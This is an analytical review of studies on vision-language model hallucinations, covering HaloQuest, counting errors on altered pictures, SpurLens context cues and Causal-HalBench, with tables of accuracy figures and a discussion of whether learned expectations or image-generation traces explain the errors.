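Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024), in *HaloQuest*, collected real and generated pictures that were unusual but understandable, such as a dog dressed in newspaper. They paired them with three types of question:

- A false-premise question assumes something that the picture contradicts, like asking for the colour of a hat when nobody wears one. A good answer rejects the assumption.
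- An insufficient-context question asks for something that the picture can't reveal, like the dog's name. A good answer admits this.
- A visually challenging question asks about a detail that is there but hard to make out, for example by requiring the model to count objects or judge their positions.

The test set has 304, 121 and 183 questions of these types. Human raters judged the answers. Of the 16 models, 14 did better on the generated pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

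| Model | Generated pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (13B) | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| BLIP-2 (12B) | 24.8 | 14.3 |
| InstructBLIP (12B) | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.7 | 78.7 |

This looks like the opposite of the synthetic gap that Gao and colleagues found, but HaloQuest's real and generated pictures also differ in their subjects and in the questions asked about them. The real ones are a random sample from Open Images, a large photograph collection, while the generated ones come from online galleries of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion images.

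The mix of question types alone could produce the gap between LLaVA's scores on generated and real pictures. LLaVA got 30.6% of the visually challenging questions right but under 3% of the other two types. If visually challenging questions made up 35% of the questions about generated pictures and 21% of those about real ones, its two scores would differ by four points even if a picture's origin had no effect. The same mix would account for only about 3 points of BLIP-2's 10.5-point gap, so the real pictures or their questions must also have been harder for BLIP-2 in some other way.

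HaloQuest shows that generated pictures are not always harder than real ones, so any harm from a generator's marks was smaller than the combined effect of the other differences between the two kinds of picture. For some models, question type also mattered much more than whether a picture was generated or real. GPT-4 answered 80.6% of the insufficient-context questions correctly and 46.9% of the visually challenging ones, while its scores on generated and real pictures differed by less than four points.

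Models' scores on the two sets were also highly correlated (r = 0.97), but this doesn't show that an image's origin has no effect. The correlation would be just as high if every model scored ten points lower on the generated pictures.

### Familiar things with one change

HaloQuest's false-premise questions contain a misleading assumption. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) instead paired altered pictures with neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question about the 66 unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures in the main test was 17.05%.

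| Picture | Made with | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal with an extra leg | image generator | 2.1 |
| Altered car or shoe logo | image generator | 6.1 |
| Flag with a star or stripe added or removed | computer program | 9.3 |
| Chessboard with a piece removed or replaced | computer program | 26.3 |
| Game board with a row or column added or removed | computer program | 2.3 |
| Grid with one cell that breaks the pattern | computer program | 22.4 |
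| Optical illusion, original or altered | computer program | 50.9 |

The illusions raise the average because they use yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. The average for the other six tasks is 11.4%.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models recognise the subjects, but not that they can count, because a model that knows dogs have four legs can answer correctly without looking at the legs. The wrong answers on altered pictures are more informative. For animals, 94.14% of them matched the familiar number of legs, although a model that overlooked one of five legs would also answer four.

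Changing how recognisable the subject is gives better evidence that expectations affect answers. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above the otherwise unchanged picture, average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. When they removed the background, accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of answers matching the familiar answer fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The effect of removing the background is harder to interpret, because doing so also makes the relevant part easier to find.

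Expectations aren't the only problem, because a model can stop giving the usual number and still miscount an animal's legs. The researchers gave two models a pair of labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13.0% of the time, down from 97.3%, but its accuracy was still only 8.3%. People counted the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

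A program drew the flags and game boards, so an image generator's fingerprint can't explain the errors on them. A fingerprint shared by all the altered animals also doesn't explain why models answer "two" for chickens and "four" for dogs. Image size made little difference, although resizing leaves one of the traces that encoders detect most easily.

Most of these errors, such as overlooking a fifth leg, are misses rather than object hallucinations. The cases closest to hallucination are those where the researchers removed an item that the expected count still includes. On the patterned grids, accuracy was 17.3% after a removal and 27.6% after a replacement or addition.

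### Does the extra leg reach the language model?

To find out where the information gets lost, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes inside a LLaVA-OneVision model with a SigLIP encoder and a language model of half a billion parameters. The probes had to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals, or four plain rectangles from five, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Source of the answer | Legs (%) | Rectangles (%) |
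|---|---|---|
| Probe before the projector | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the projector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe in the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The VLM's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The VLM answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides this information with memorised knowledge.

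The probe may have used a shortcut of its own. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the animal pictures and then edited them to add a fifth leg. If the four-legged pictures did not go through a second edit, a probe could separate the two groups by traces of the edit without detecting any legs. A suitable control would have the generator edit the four-legged pictures too, without changing the number of legs.

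The rectangles have no familiar number to bias the count, but the VLM was still right only 65.5% of the time. Its last layer distinguished them perfectly, so this small model evidently has trouble turning visual information into a count even without a learned expectation to mislead it.

Training can help. Molmo-72B, a VLM that can mark the position of each item it counts, was right about 90.1% of the altered animals when it marked the items. The much larger commercial models averaged 2.1% on the same task.

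Newer general-purpose models have improved unevenly. GPT-5 reached 84.7% on altered chessboards but only 4.8% on legs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also reports lower accuracy on counterfactual images than on ordinary ones, by 47.4 points for questions about direction and 42.0 points for questions about spatial relations. The counterfactual images were made by editing, so editing traces and unexpected content could both contribute. *CounterCount* (2026), another test of counting against expectations, argues that VLMs inherit such expectations from their underlying language models.

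### Feeders without birds

Expectations can also come from the surroundings. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, developed an automatic way to find visible context cues that lead a VLM to report an absent object:

1. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear near the object, and a series of filters removes unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself.
2. An object detector searches for each of these cues in photographs that don't contain the object, and ranks the photographs by its confidence that the cue is there.
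3. The VLM answers three versions of the question "Is there a bird in the image?" for the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, usually 50 or 100 from each end.
4. The cue with the largest difference in false "yes" answers becomes the main cue for that object.

In symbols, the difference is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{cue, no object}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no cue, no object})$$

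The strongest cue for birds was a feeder for LLaVA-1.6 (a gap of 18.3 points), a pond for Qwen2-VL (3.0 points) and the sky for Llama 3.2 (7.8 points). The next table gives the average rate of false "yes" answers without and with the main cue, in per cent.

| Model | COCO photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 1.8 → 13.5 | 0.5 → 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 0.3 → 6.8 | 1.9 → 18.8 |
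| Llama 3.2 | 3.8 → 18.1 | 0.5 → 9.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2.7 → 21.8 | 1.0 → 18.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 → 11.2 | 0.2 → 5.2 |

These are invented objects in ordinary photographs, so no image generator is involved. The effect appears in detailed descriptions as well as in answers to yes-or-no questions. When Qwen2-VL described COCO photographs in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of descriptions with the cue and 1.4% without it.

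The rates with the cue are somewhat inflated because the method picks the largest of many differences, which will be partly due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues checked this for the recognition of present objects. LLaVA-1.6's average gap on COCO was 16.0 points, while picking the best of 16 random rankings gave a gap of 8.4 points. They report no such baseline for hallucination, but they also ran a test that didn't select the strongest result, using an existing collection of pictures that contain a misleading cue without the object. LLaVA-1.6 falsely reported the object 12.5% of the time on these pictures, compared with 2.2% on random pictures.

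A few of these gaps may reflect disagreement about what a word covers. LLaVA-1.6's largest gap was 83.0 points, for potted plants when a vase was present, and a vase of flowers is arguably a potted plant. Its gap for sandwiches when mustard was present was 66.7 points, and many of those pictures probably show hot dogs. But these two objects account for only about 2 points of the 19.2-point average gap over 76 objects.

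A more serious limitation is that the pictures with and without a feeder are different photographs. People may photograph feeders with long lenses, as they do birds, so the lens's trace could contribute to the 18.3 points. Painting out the feeder in each photograph would separate the feeder's effect from the lens's, as long as the control pictures had an equally large area painted over elsewhere.

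### Testing the encoder on its own

Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether context effects arise before the language model. They averaged Qwen2-VL's image tokens into one vector per image and trained a linear classifier to recognise each of 15 objects, such as a dog sled. They compared its accuracy on photographs with strong and weak context cues. In the largest version of the test, accuracy differed by an average of 8.2 points, similar to the full model's difference of about 6.

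They conclude that the encoder is largely responsible. But a classifier trained on photographs of dog sleds in snow can itself learn to rely on the snow, even if the encoder represents sled and snow separately. The test therefore shows that context can be read from the image tokens, which is hardly surprising, but not that the encoder confuses context with the object. The vectors also have 3,584 numbers, the width of the language model's input, so they apparently come from after the projector. The test also measures how well the classifier recognises objects that are present, not how often it wrongly detects absent ones.

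### Replacing the usual companion

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the context directly, using an image generator to replace one object in 757 COCO photographs with something that rarely appears in such a scene. In one picture, a bear replaces a skier. They then asked models about the skis, which are still there, the bear, and an absent object that often accompanies people, such as a snowboard.

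If the skier makes a model expect a snowboard, replacing the skier should reduce false reports of snowboards. The rate of false "yes" answers did fall for all nine models:

| Model | Original photographs (%) | Edited pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 24.8 | 14.6 |
| InternVL2.5 | 27.6 | 20.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.4 | 1.9 |

For the other four models, the drop was between 0.2 and 1.1 points, so the usual companion matters a lot for some models and very little for others. The decrease is still useful evidence, because the edited pictures are partly synthetic and the rate should have gone up if a generator's marks generally made models invent objects.

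The other two measures are less helpful. Models recognised the remaining objects 1.8 to 8.1 points less often after the edit, but Xu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may have damaged those objects. Their "hallucination rate" for the inserted object is a miss rate, because it counts cases where the model denies that the bear is there.

Captions gave the opposite result. LLaVA-NeXT's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ was 38.8% on the edited pictures and 29.0% on the whole set, which implies about 11% on the originals. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to learned associations between objects, but it could also come from generation artefacts, objects that the generator added, or an answer key that omits the inserted object.

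### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations make different predictions when a test changes only one thing at a time:

| Change to the picture | If content and expectations cause the errors | If non-semantic traces cause them |
|---|---|---|
| Save a photograph at another JPEG quality, or pass it through a generator's decoder | Invented objects stay the same | Invented objects change |
| Paint out the feeder, with the same processing in the control pictures | Fewer reports of birds | No difference from the control |
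| Draw an altered flag with a program | The familiar count persists | No error due to a generator |
| Write the subject's name above the picture | More answers match the familiar one | No change |

The results for flags and written names favour learned expectations. Replacing the skier is similar to painting out the feeder, and its results also favour expectations, though weakly for most models. The first test would provide the most direct evidence for non-semantic traces, but no published study appears to have run it with subtle changes and counted the invented objects.

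Some findings don't fit either explanation well. For example, LLaVA-1.5 falsely reported people and skis in noise images, and objects unrelated to the scene in restyled photographs.

Nor do the explanations exclude each other. Suppose the probability $p$ that a model reports a bird depends on the visual evidence $e$, the context $c$ and a non-semantic trace $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = e + c + t$$

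Let $e$ be −4 when there is no bird. A feeder adds 2, and a trace that was common in the model's training photographs of birds adds 1. The model then reports a bird this often:

| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| No feeder | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Feeder | 11.9% | 26.9% |

The trace adds about 3 percentage points without a feeder and 15 with one. An experiment that varied compression or camera only in pictures with little context could therefore miss most of the trace's effect.
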